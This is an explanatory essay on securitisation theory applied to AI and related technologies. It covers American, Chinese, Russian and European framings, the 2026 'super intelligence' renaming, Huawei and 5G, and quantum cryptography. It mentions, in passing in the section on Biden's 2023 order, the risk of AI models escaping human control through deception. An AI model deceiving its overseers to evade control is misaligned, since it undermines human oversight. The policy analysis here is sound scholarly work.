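# Securitisation of AI and other emerging technologies by the great powers, and whether broad-participation governance can constrain it

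## What does it mean to turn a technology into a security matter?

In the study of international politics, securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that measures outside normal politics become acceptable. Over the past decade governments have increasingly spoken this way about artificial intelligence (AI), advanced computer chips, quantum computing and biotechnology. Officials rely on such language when they classify research, ban chip sales to a rival or reject international limits. Governments have also tried, through the United Nations, a series of AI summits and several rounds of weapons talks, to produce rules that all or most states could share. Whether shared rules can restrain securitisation depends in part on what it consists of and how it gains acceptance.

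### From a claim to an emergency measure

Securitisation theory comes from the Copenhagen School of scholars. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave it its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), building on earlier work such as Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). Wæver treated the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, like a promise or a bet. A state's representative who calls a development a security problem claims, in Wæver's words, "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

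The scheme has five parts. The securitising actor is the person or body that makes the claim. The referent object is whatever the actor says is under threat, such as a nation, a political system or humanity. The threat is an alleged danger to that object's survival, which the actor presents as so pressing that other business must wait. The actor uses this threat to justify an extraordinary measure, a step that would meet resistance in normal politics. The audience then accepts or rejects the claim.

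Suppose a minister tells parliament that a rival will soon have a quantum computer able to read the army's messages, and asks for power to stop physicists from publishing. The minister is the actor, the nation is the referent object, the rival's computer is the threat, and the ban on publishing is the extraordinary measure. The minister has made a securitising move, but it succeeds only if the relevant audience, here parliament, accepts it.

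Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, sets out the conditions that the Copenhagen scholars thought would help a securitising move succeed. It helps if the speaker holds a position of authority and follows the "grammar" of security, which stresses survival and urgency. It also helps if the alleged danger has features that people already associate with threats.

Wæver did not think that more security was always better. He argued that calling pollution a security problem frames it in terms of attack and defence and gives the state the leading role, and that those in power can use the label to gain control of an issue. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, connects this worry with the security dilemma, in which one state takes steps to protect itself, others cannot tell whether those steps are defensive and take their own precautions,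 and everyone ends up less secure.

### What would count as success

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde were inconsistent about what shows that a securitising move has worked. In one passage they require only that the argument resonate enough to legitimise emergency measures. Elsewhere they list emergency action and rule-breaking among the components of securitisation. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, reads them as saying that audience acceptance makes an issue securitised, while extraordinary measures make the securitisation "successful". She finds this test of success too narrow, because democracies often respond to threats with ordinary legislation.

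Mark Salter, one of the scholars she discusses, looks instead for public debate, for acceptance of both the claim and the remedy, and for a new policy or new executive powers. Floyd objects that a government may have wanted the new policy anyway. In her own three-step test, an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, the actor or someone following its instructions changes behaviour, and the actor then justifies the change by citing that threat. Floyd does not require an honest motive, so by her test a leader who invokes a threat to win funds or status has still securitised the issue.

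To apply this to a technology, a researcher can look for a vote or poll that records acceptance, a measure that departs from earlier practice, and an official reason that ties the measure to the threat. Floyd counts new laws and emergency powers as exceptional, along with the use of existing security machinery on an issue it had not handled before. Extending arms-export licensing to commercial chips would meet that description even if no one declared an emergency.

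Acceptance can also be partial. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a review of the field, recounts Paul Roe's study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win the public's moral support, but Parliament's formal agreement was enough for the invasion to go ahead. It would be odd, though, to say that Britain as a whole had accepted the threat.

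### Security made by routine

Much security policy involves no dramatic speech. Researchers in what some call the Paris School study police officers, border guards, intelligence officers and the tools they use. Didier Bigo argues that such professionals have drawn migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking into a single "security continuum", so that each looks like a case for the same methods. Balzacq found that linking the European Union's information-exchange databases had a similar effect, widening the range of officials who work as security professionals. Basaran found that airport waiting zones, which look exceptional, often rest on ordinary laws.

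On this view, a technology can become a security matter through an entry on a control list, a visa check on a foreign doctoral student or a questionnaire for suppliers. Because nobody has to persuade the public, the process is harder to see and to reverse. Seloom (2025), in *Securitising AI*, applies the idea to the Gulf monarchies and finds that they securitise AI through infrastructure as well as through speech. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, argues that the Copenhagen theory explains well why AI reached the security agenda but explains little of what governments then do, which depends on each system's institutions.

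### Threat, risk and the way back

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) distinguish two kinds of security language. Threat framing names an enemy and calls for urgent defence, while risk framing describes possible harms and calls for precaution and regulation. The paper contrasts both with normal politics, adapting a scheme by Rhinard and colleagues.

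| | What the speaker describes | What the speaker asks for | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat framing | Direct harm to something whose survival is at stake | Defence against an outside danger | Secrecy, action without the usual constraints |
| Risk framing | Conditions that could lead to harm | Better governance, more resilience | Precaution, safety margins |
| Normal politics | A manageable issue | The best balance of costs and benefits | Trade-offs with other goods |

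Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American texts on this basis. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the President and Congress, 10.67% of the coded passages concerned militarisation and 3.34% regulation. The commission also referred to China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.60% concerned militarisation and 20.32% regulation. The counts show how two official bodies with different mandates write. They measure securitising moves, but not whether those moves persuaded anybody and so succeeded.

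Floyd doubts that analysts should distinguish threats from risks at all. Officials who respond to a danger with routine regulation may still regard that regulation as security policy, and a scholar who classifies it as "risk" disregards their view. This is a fair point about motives, but the distinction is still useful for AI because the two framings can justify different policies. A named enemy is a reason to keep secrets from that enemy, while a shared hazard can be a reason to exchange information.

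The referent object, meaning the thing to be protected, also matters. In macrosecuritisation, a term from Buzan and Wæver, it is humanity as a whole. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give as an example the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also include the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, but classify their framing as one of risk because they call for international governance and avoid emergency powers. National and global framings can support each other. For example, a government that fears AI-designed pathogens may require its own companies to build in safeguards that also benefit people abroad. The framings can also conflict, and Sears, whom Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite, blames rivalry between great powers for the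 failure of earlier macrosecuritisations.

Desecuritisation is the reverse process, in which an issue moves from the language and procedures of security back into ordinary politics. A desecuritised technology can still be regulated. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that drug makers and aircraft builders already have similar duties, which nobody has to justify by appeal to national survival. They recommend that governments treat AI more like those industries.

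### A worked example: Putin in 2017

On 1 September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, spoke to pupils in the Yaroslavl region at the start of the school year. He told them that artificial intelligence was the future for all humankind and brought opportunities and threats that were hard to predict. He then made a remark that was widely quoted: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

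Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reported that Putin also called it undesirable for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how with the whole world, as it shared its nuclear technology. The Associated Press (2017) reported the same warning and promise.

Putin, as a head of state, is clearly a securitising actor with all the authority the theory requires. The threat is only partly present, because he spoke of unpredictable dangers and a possible monopolist but named no enemy and did not say that Russia's survival depended on the outcome. The nearest thing to a referent object is in his opening remarks, in the Kremlin's transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), where he told the pupils that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to maintain its sovereignty. He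 was talking about science and technology in general, and he added that he had competitors in mind, not enemies.

Putin's speech was a fragment of a securitising move. It proposed no extraordinary measure. He asked his listeners to choose a profession early and work at it. The speech also lacked an audience in the theory's sense, because the organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, and none of them could grant or refuse him any power. Nor did he use a threat to justify a change of behaviour, as Floyd's test requires.

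Abroad, however, some news outlets presented Putin's line as a Russian plan to take over the world, as Meyer noted. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) opened by crediting Putin with bringing AI out of the laboratories and "to the forefront of international politics". Officials in other countries who quote the line can add the enemy, the nation in danger and the request for money or powers that Putin left out.

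### Objections and replies

Critics have complained most about the concept of the audience. Wæver himself has conceded that it needs a better definition, and Balzacq and colleagues point out that a single move may face several audiences at once. Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations. Stritzel asks what persuasion can mean when the speaker is a dictator, a question that bears directly on Russia and China.

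One reply, which Balzacq and colleagues favour, is to look for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers the actor. For an American sanctions law that would be Congress, regardless of public opinion. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* also focuses on how to identify the audiences an actor must persuade. Floyd drops the requirement that an audience approve. She argues that a securitising move is a warning to an aggressor or a promise to protect someone, and neither needs anybody's permission. Her version fits authoritarian states better, since even a dictator has to give subordinates orders, and orders tend to include reasons. But it doesn't distinguish a government that convinced its parliament from one that ignored it.

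The theory is also hard to prove wrong. If a tough policy follows a speech, the analyst can credit the speech, and if nothing follows, can record a failed move. Balzacq and colleagues add that researchers have mostly studied successes, and that it is hard to choose between explanations without clear criteria for acceptance. Tests such as Salter's and Floyd's partly address this, because a case can fail them. But passing Floyd's test shows only that a threat claim, an action and a justification came in that order. Finding out whether the government would have acted without the claim requires comparison with other countries or periods.

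The Copenhagen scholars deliberately set aside the question of whether a threat is real. Stritzel explains that they borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin the view that speech acts succeed or fail rather than being true or false, which shifts attention from whether a danger exists to what happens when someone declares it. A realist will answer that a state facing an adversary with a decisive technological lead has more urgent concerns than how it describes the threat. The defence is that people can accept a false claim or fail to recognise a real danger. Balzacq and colleagues recall that George W. Bush convinced a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held ready stocks of weapons of mass destruction, while serious dangers sometimes lack a persuasive advocate. Calling a statement a securitising move therefore doesn't accuse the speaker of bad faith, and judging whether the measure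 was wise requires separate evidence about the technology and the rival.

### The instruments that might set limits

Extraordinary measures are mostly national, but efforts to limit them largely use broad-participation mechanisms. These are forums or instruments open to all or most states, whatever their technological power, and they differ in legal force and in how states make decisions.

A treaty legally binds only the states that choose to join it, usually by signing and then ratifying it under their own constitutional procedures. Most treaties also let members withdraw. Security interests can also support a treaty. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states gave up biological weapons programmes out of national interest before negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention.

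A resolution of the UN General Assembly is easier to obtain. Each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto, unlike in the Security Council. Outside the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget, a resolution is a recommendation. It records what most governments are willing to say in public, and states that voted against it have no legal duty to follow it. A political declaration is a text that states endorse without legal obligation, often at a summit or by adding their names to a list that other states can join later. Because declarations need no ratification, governments can agree on them within months, and later governments can drop them just as quickly.

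The voting rule often decides what a text can contain. Under majority rule, a large group of states can adopt strong wording over the objections of powerful states, which may then ignore it. Under a consensus rule, any state can block a decision, which keeps the great powers in the negotiations but lets each of them stop anything it dislikes. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, was put to both procedures. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final negotiating conference. Supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Russia abstained and has never joined, and the United States signed the treaty but did not ratify it.

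## How do the United States, China, Russia and Europe describe AI as a security matter?

The American, Chinese, Russian and European governments all treat AI as a security matter, but they disagree about what needs protecting. American presidents have spoken mostly about their country's technological lead, while Chinese leaders have spoken mostly about stability at home. Vladimir Putin speaks of Russia's independence from foreign technology, and EU legislators have concentrated on the health and rights of people who encounter AI products. This choice of referent object affects which agreements a government will sign. A government that fears losing its lead may see an international limit on AI as a danger, while one that fears faulty products may welcome it.

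### The United States: from a list of harms to a race

In the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden describes AI as having "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". He lists the perils as fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, then lost jobs and weaker competition, and finally risks to national security. The order pays special attention to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks, for example by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks or escaping human control through deception. Biden also promised to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

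A year later, Biden (2024) took a harder tone in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, warning the heads of the defence, intelligence and other departments that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it moved slowly. He made it a national security priority to let skilled foreign AI specialists into the country, ordered a review of how well the intelligence services watched for threats to American AI, and put further instructions in a classified annex. Officials briefing the press were more specific about the competitors, and SpaceDaily quoted one as saying that "countries like China" saw similar opportunities to modernise their armed forces. But Biden kept much of the earlier emphasis on risk, including voluntary safety tests before models reached the public, and wrote that American success would depend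 on global norms as well as on better technology.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order when he returned to office in January 2025, and the White House told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under it. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that July. In an opening statement, Trump called it "a national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On its web page for the plan, the White House described the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and listed measures for winning it, including countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies and closing loopholes in the export controls on chips.

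The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, instructs the US government's standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It also instructs the agency to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and the intelligence services to gather information on foreign frontier AI projects. The plan still describes the workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and recommends research to make them more predictable, partly so that the armed forces can use them. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the American law firm Steptoe, concludes that the plan's security provisions are broad enough to affect the whole AI industry, not only defence contractors.

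Trump has described AI threats in stronger language than Biden did, but has not imposed stricter duties on American companies. Biden compelled the largest developers to report on their models. In June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that acknowledges "new national security considerations" raised by advanced AI. It put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, in charge of deciding which commercial models have dangerous hacking abilities. The NSA and other agencies were to develop classified tests for these abilities. Under a voluntary scheme, developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. By Floyd's standard, involving the NSA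 in the assessment of commercial software counts as exceptional. A government that sees a foreign rival as the main danger has a reason to leave domestic firms alone, because those firms are competing with the rival.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to explain why American texts on AI differ so much. They studied twenty-five texts from government bodies, American technical organisations and experts, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with thirty codes, some taken from securitisation theory and others added after a first reading, then counted how often pairs of codes occurred together. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once, while "militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times. The US government used both the language of regulation and risk and the language of militarization and adversaries. Two texts used no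 security language, including a statement on AI and development by Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken.

The paper mainly attributes the difference to institutional roles, since bodies with a defence mandate talk about enemies and civilian departments talk about risks. It also considers party politics, because most of the threat-framed documents came from Trump's first term, but calls the evidence inconclusive. For example, Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government dealt mostly with indirect risks. The paper covers only two news outlets, which is a narrow sample of the press, and reports no check on whether a second reader would have coded the passages the same way.

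The texts in the study also predate Trump's second term, and what followed gives some support to each explanation. Biden's language hardened when he addressed the security agencies, as the institutional account would predict. But a defence mandate can't explain why the Action Plan opens with a race for dominance, because the plan is a general policy document that covers workers' training and scientific data as well as defence.

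### "Super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said American documents would now call the technology "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" made it "sound fake". RedState's *Trump* (2026), an account on a conservative news site, quotes the speech at length. Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He promised to encourage the technology while the Department of Justice kept watch, which Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026) also reports. According to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026), he likened warnings about AI safety to warnings about climate change.

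Trump's speech is an unusual case for securitisation theory. He named China as a competitor, but the danger he asked his listeners to reject was foreign supervision. He wanted to protect the American lead and the freedom to extend it. The measure that followed was a refusal to accept that supervision, which required no new powers or vote in Congress.

A week later he signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports and websites. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines SI using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which Biden had also used in 2023. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, including a program that suggests films. Researchers,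 by contrast, generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses humans, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition reflecting the abilities of today's best systems. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the new name conveys the technology's "true capabilities".

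The order on the new name mentions no enemy or danger, only promise and "limitless opportunities". Hindustan Times describes the aim as improving the technology's image at a time when 71% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter safeguards and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. On that account, the order is a branding exercise aimed at American voters. Trump later said that people who did not use the new name were "the enemy". Giella reported that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in early December 2026.

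The name "super intelligence" may cause more trouble abroad. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that China had agreed to use it in a planned dialogue between the two governments. An American lawyer could then read a promise about "super intelligence" as covering every spam filter, while a scientist could read it as covering only machines that do not yet exist.

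### China: one word for safety and security

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean that a chatbot should not give dangerous medical advice, that hackers should not break into it, or that it should not spread ideas the Communist Party regards as subversive. Party doctrine encourages this broad usage. Since 2014 Xi Jinping has promoted a "holistic" view of national security that covers politics, the economy, culture and technology as well as territory.

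Under the doctrine, security is the precondition for development and development guarantees security, a formula that Xi often repeats. By this reasoning, slow technological development is a security problem if China depends on foreign chips, and unrest caused by AI-generated rumours is a security failure that puts growth at risk. The State Council, China's cabinet, used both arguments in its 2017 AI plan, which described the technology as a new focus of international competition and as a tool for maintaining social stability. The doctrine fits the Copenhagen scheme badly because the scheme assumes a line between normal politics and emergencies, and a government that regards security as part of all policy has little need to announce that it is moving from one to the other.

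Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, examined official discourse on AI and argued that Beijing securitises the technology to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. On this reading, these groups are the audience because the central government needs their effort, even if it doesn't need their votes. Zeng traces this securitisation to long-standing anxiety about technological weakness, the Communist Party's concern for its own survival and growing tension with other great powers. He also warns that it could backfire, because an inward-looking, nationalist approach to technology may damage the industry that the government wants to lead the world.

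Zeng's argument helps with an old problem in securitisation theory, which is how to identify the audience in an authoritarian state. It is weaker as an account of motive, because a leadership that sincerely believed the country was in danger would also try to rouse officials and companies, in much the same words. Zeng also wrote before October 2022, when the United States imposed sweeping chip controls that gave Chinese officials a more concrete danger to point to.

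Chinese officials speak differently to international audiences. In July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point plan to one such audience in Shanghai. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* describes it as concerned mainly with international governance, standards and norms. Just Security, an online journal on law and security, points out that the Chinese plan avoids mentioning the United States or any other country, while the American plan singles out China. *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, summarises the Chinese position as consensus at the UN, respect for sovereignty and fair access for developing countries. A year earlier, the Chinese government had issued a plan to help poorer countries build AI capacity "for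 good and for all".

Sovereignty connects China's diplomatic language about AI with its security language. The principle that entitles a poor country to choose its own AI policy also lets China reject foreign complaints about its censorship. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, Beijing objected to exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, a clear reference to the United States, which it did not name. In April 2025 Xi told the Party's Politburo that China must become self-reliant in AI, and at the same meeting called the technology a potential public good for the whole world. The diplomatic language may still be partly for show. PYMNTS calls China's AI leadership a tool of soft power, and promises of access suit a country that wants foreign customers for its models.

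### Russia: sovereignty and monopoly

When Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, he also warned against monopoly, and he has returned to that warning more often than to the claim about world rule. The national AI strategy he approved in October 2019 lists technological sovereignty as a principle, meaning that Russia should secure the independence it needs, mainly by using its own AI technology. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, he complained that Western search engines and generative models often ignored Russian culture, and called a foreign monopoly in this field unacceptable and dangerous for Russia.

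The referent object is Russia's independence, and the threat is a foreign monopoly that could shut the country out or shape what its citizens read. This framing comes closer to a complete securitising move than the 2017 speech did, but the remedy is still mostly industrial policy, with state support for Russian models and a preference for Russian suppliers.

A country that trails in AI has an obvious interest in denouncing monopoly, and the leading country has an interest in praising competition. Russia's fear of dependence is still reasonable, because many Western technology companies withdrew after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and governments restricted exports of advanced chips to it. To Moscow, the "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance that Trump's Action Plan seeks is the danger Putin describes. Russian officials can therefore support sharing technology and respecting sovereignty while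 opposing limits on what Russia builds. None of the three studies discussed here covers Russia, so the evidence is a handful of speeches and strategies, which give little indication of how consistently other officials speak this way.

### Europe: protected persons and a renamed institute

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. A system that screens job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk, and its developer must show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The Act is meant to protect individuals from harm or unfair treatment, and the threat may come from a careless local company.

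Europe's caution about naming enemies is partly due to its laws, as well as its values. Member states remain responsible for national security, and the AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Union regulates AI largely through its powers over the single market, so the Act, its main text on AI, reads like product legislation. The Act does not give the whole European view, because defence ministries buy military AI outside its scope.

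European leaders have also begun to use the language of dependence. The Independent News' *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at UN General Assembly* reports that at the UN in September 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said he wanted no one to become "the vassal of one of the great powers" and proposed pooling investment to build an advanced open-source model and share it. Macron, the leader of an American ally, was making the same complaint about monopoly as Putin. Ahead of the same assembly, more than twenty countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures because AI might outrun human control. Their appeal is a case of macrosecuritisation in risk form, since its referent object was humanity and its remedy was regulation.

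Britain, which is outside the EU, has moved towards describing AI in terms of security. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also said that the institute's work would not change. If both statements were accurate, bias and freedom of speech had never been central to its work, and the new name signalled to allies and voters which dangers the government took seriously. A few months later the Trump administration also dropped the word "safety" when it renamed the American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though its new name emphasised commerce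 rather than security.

### Mapping the words

Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang compare these vocabularies in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, using official texts from 2023 to 2025 that include the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program built a network of terms for each power by linking pairs that appeared in the same fifteen-word window more often than chance would predict. It also linked some common terms that this rule would have left out.

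The paper then measures each term's position in the network. Degree centrality is the share of the other terms that a term is linked to. The published scores are all multiples of one forty-ninth, which implies networks of fifty terms, so the EU's 0.367 for "high risk" means links to 18 of the other 49. Eigenvector centrality also counts links, but gives more weight to links with terms that are themselves well connected. Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) measures how strongly two terms tend to appear together. For terms x and y it is log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))] divided by −log₂P(x,y), where P is the share of windows containing the term or the pair. It equals 0 when the terms appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always appear together.

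| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | high risk (0.367), AI system (0.327) | risk (0.388), AI (0.367) | *anquan* (0.286), AI (0.245) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455), notified body (0.451) | education (0.437), employment (0.401) | generated content (0.484), labelling (0.460) |
| Closest to "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) | health (0.517), security (0.319) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

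Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. The EU treats AI as a product to certify before sale, which is why conformity assessment (checking a product against the rules) and notified bodies (the organisations authorised to do the checking) are so prominent in the network. American officials treat AI as a system whose reliability engineers can improve, with each sector managing its own risks. Chinese officials treat it as a service whose output must not disturb social order. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and warn that governments can sign a text on "AI safety" in good faith and then do unrelated things.

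The figures support the European part of this argument best. In the EU texts, 715 of the 975 windows containing "health" also contain "safety", although stock phrases joining the two words must account for many of these. The American finding is much weaker. "Robustness" appears in only fifteen windows, the number a single mention produces with a sliding fifteen-word window, so the closest association in the American column seems to rest on one sentence. "Finance" occurs six times in the American texts but still ranks among the top terms for eigenvector centrality, which would happen if it usually appeared in lists alongside education and employment.

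The paper also describes *anquan* as a "super-node" that holds the Chinese network together, though its degree centrality (0.286) is the same as that of "safety" in the European and American networks. No term in the Chinese network scores higher than *anquan*, whereas at least one term in each of the other two scores higher than "safety".

The choice of texts matters even more. The American terms that Guo and Zhang list include privacy, discrimination and consumer, but not adversary, military or China. The commission report that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded, by contrast, is full of references to China. Both results are correct for the documents studied, but each study alone would give a different picture of the United States. The same problem undermines Guo and Zhang's claim against realists, who attribute the failure to agree on AI rules to competition for power. Guo and Zhang argue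 that the governments can't be competing over a single asset because they are not governing the same object, but texts on civilian regulation would not reveal a contest over chips or military AI. They acknowledge that policy texts record an ideal rather than its enforcement, and that a snapshot of 2023 to 2025 may date quickly. Trump has already revoked the one American text they name.

### Motive and effect

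Counting words can show what officials say is in danger, whom they blame and what remedy they ask for, but not why they speak as they do. When Trump says that whoever wins superintelligence wins, he may believe it, he may be courting the companies that build the technology, or he may be preparing to refuse a treaty. Public texts are also a biased sample of what governments think, because officials write them for publication. Biden's 2024 memorandum put its more sensitive instructions on adversaries' use of AI in a classified annex, and the tests that Trump ordered in June 2026 are also classified.

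It is also hard to judge a speech's effects from its text. If new export controls follow a speech about Chinese competition, the speech may have caused them, or it may have announced a decision that officials had already made. To tell which, a historian would need internal papers and the dates of budgets and drafts. Translation adds another difficulty because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and choosing one English word removes an ambiguity in the Chinese text.

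The two name changes offer a modest research opportunity because each took place on a known date, while officials described the underlying activity or technology as the same. A researcher could compare the dangers the British institute investigated before and after February 2025, or check whether American agencies that adopted "SI" began to buy, test or restrict anything differently from those that kept writing "AI".

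## Are quantum computing, biotechnology and telecom networks framed in the same way?

American officials say much the same about mobile networks, quantum computing and biotechnology as they do about AI. In all three fields they name China as the danger, and the government has restricted trade. *Narratives of Tech Wars* (Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann, 2023) places these fields alongside AI, chips and satellites in one contest over technological leadership between the United States, China and the EU. But governments fear different losses in each field. Their options for complaints also differ, with standards bodies for mobile networks, a treaty without inspectors for biology, and almost nothing for quantum computing.

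### Huawei and 5G

Huawei, a Chinese company founded in 1987 by a former army engineer, became the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, partly by charging less than its Western rivals. In October 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese equipment maker, could not be trusted to be free of Chinese state influence, and urged American operators to buy elsewhere. The public version of its report contained no proof that Huawei had spied through its equipment.

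Britain had the same worry and treated it as a risk to manage. From 2010, engineers at a Huawei-funded centre in Banbury searched the company's products for flaws, and from 2014 a board led by British officials oversaw their work. In 2019 the board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

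Australia broke with this approach in August 2018 by barring suppliers likely to face "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", without naming Huawei. A 2017 Chinese law obliged organisations to support state intelligence work, and Australian officials argued that 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, made it too hard to keep a risky supplier out of the sensitive parts of the system. The test concerned the company's legal position, so inspecting its products could not clear it. Lambach and colleagues observe that participants in the technology contest often treat private firms as "extensions" of their governments. There is a good argument for doing so here, because operators keep network equipment for a decade or more and the supplier regularly updates its software. A supplier whose code is clean today could still send a harmful update during a war.

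The American measures were more dramatic. In August 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment. On 15 May 2019 Trump declared a national emergency over communications technology from foreign adversaries, and the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. Eight days later Trump called Huawei very dangerous and said he could imagine including it in a trade deal. A leader who thought the company threatened the nation's survival would hardly offer to bargain over it. The issue would still count as securitised under Floyd's test, which does not depend on sincerity.

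Washington then had to persuade its allies, whose governments and parliaments were each a separate enabling audience. Officials from 32 countries met in Prague in May 2019 and produced non-binding principles on 5G security. In January 2020 the EU advised its members to restrict high-risk suppliers but left the choice of supplier to each member. By June 2023 ten of the 27 had imposed such restrictions. Canada announced a ban in 2022. German operators had bought heavily from Huawei. In 2024 they agreed with their government to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and Chinese management software from the rest by the end of 2029. Hungary continued to welcome Huawei.

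Britain reversed its policy on Huawei within six months. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government kept the company out of the core of the network and capped its share of the rest at 35%. In July it banned new purchases from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove Huawei from 5G by the end of 2027. The stated reason was a new American rule, issued in May, that cut Huawei off from chips made with American tools. The NCSC said it could no longer vouch for equipment built with substitute parts. An extraordinary measure by the United States had therefore created the technical risk that British ministers cited. Thirty-eight Conservative MPs had also rebelled over Huawei in March, and American officials had threatened to share less intelligence with countries that used its equipment. Persuasion and pressure both played a part, but the outcome doesn't show how much each contributed.

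No international forum could settle the dispute. 3GPP, an industry partnership that Huawei helped to run, sets the 5G standards for how equipment communicates, but it has no mandate to judge who can be trusted to build that equipment. China complained about Australia's ban at the World Trade Organization in 2019, but WTO rules let members plead national security. The Entity List also disrupted the standards work, because some American engineers feared that sharing technical details in a meeting with Huawei would break the law. The Commerce Department amended its rules in June 2020 so that these engineers could take part.

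### Quantum computing and the fear of stored secrets

A quantum computer uses the behaviour of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster than an ordinary computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough one could break the public-key cryptography that protects most internet traffic, such as RSA and elliptic-curve systems. No such machine exists yet, but intelligence services can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them once one is built. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA says adversaries are already doing this. The information at risk therefore includes secrets that governments and companies have already sent.

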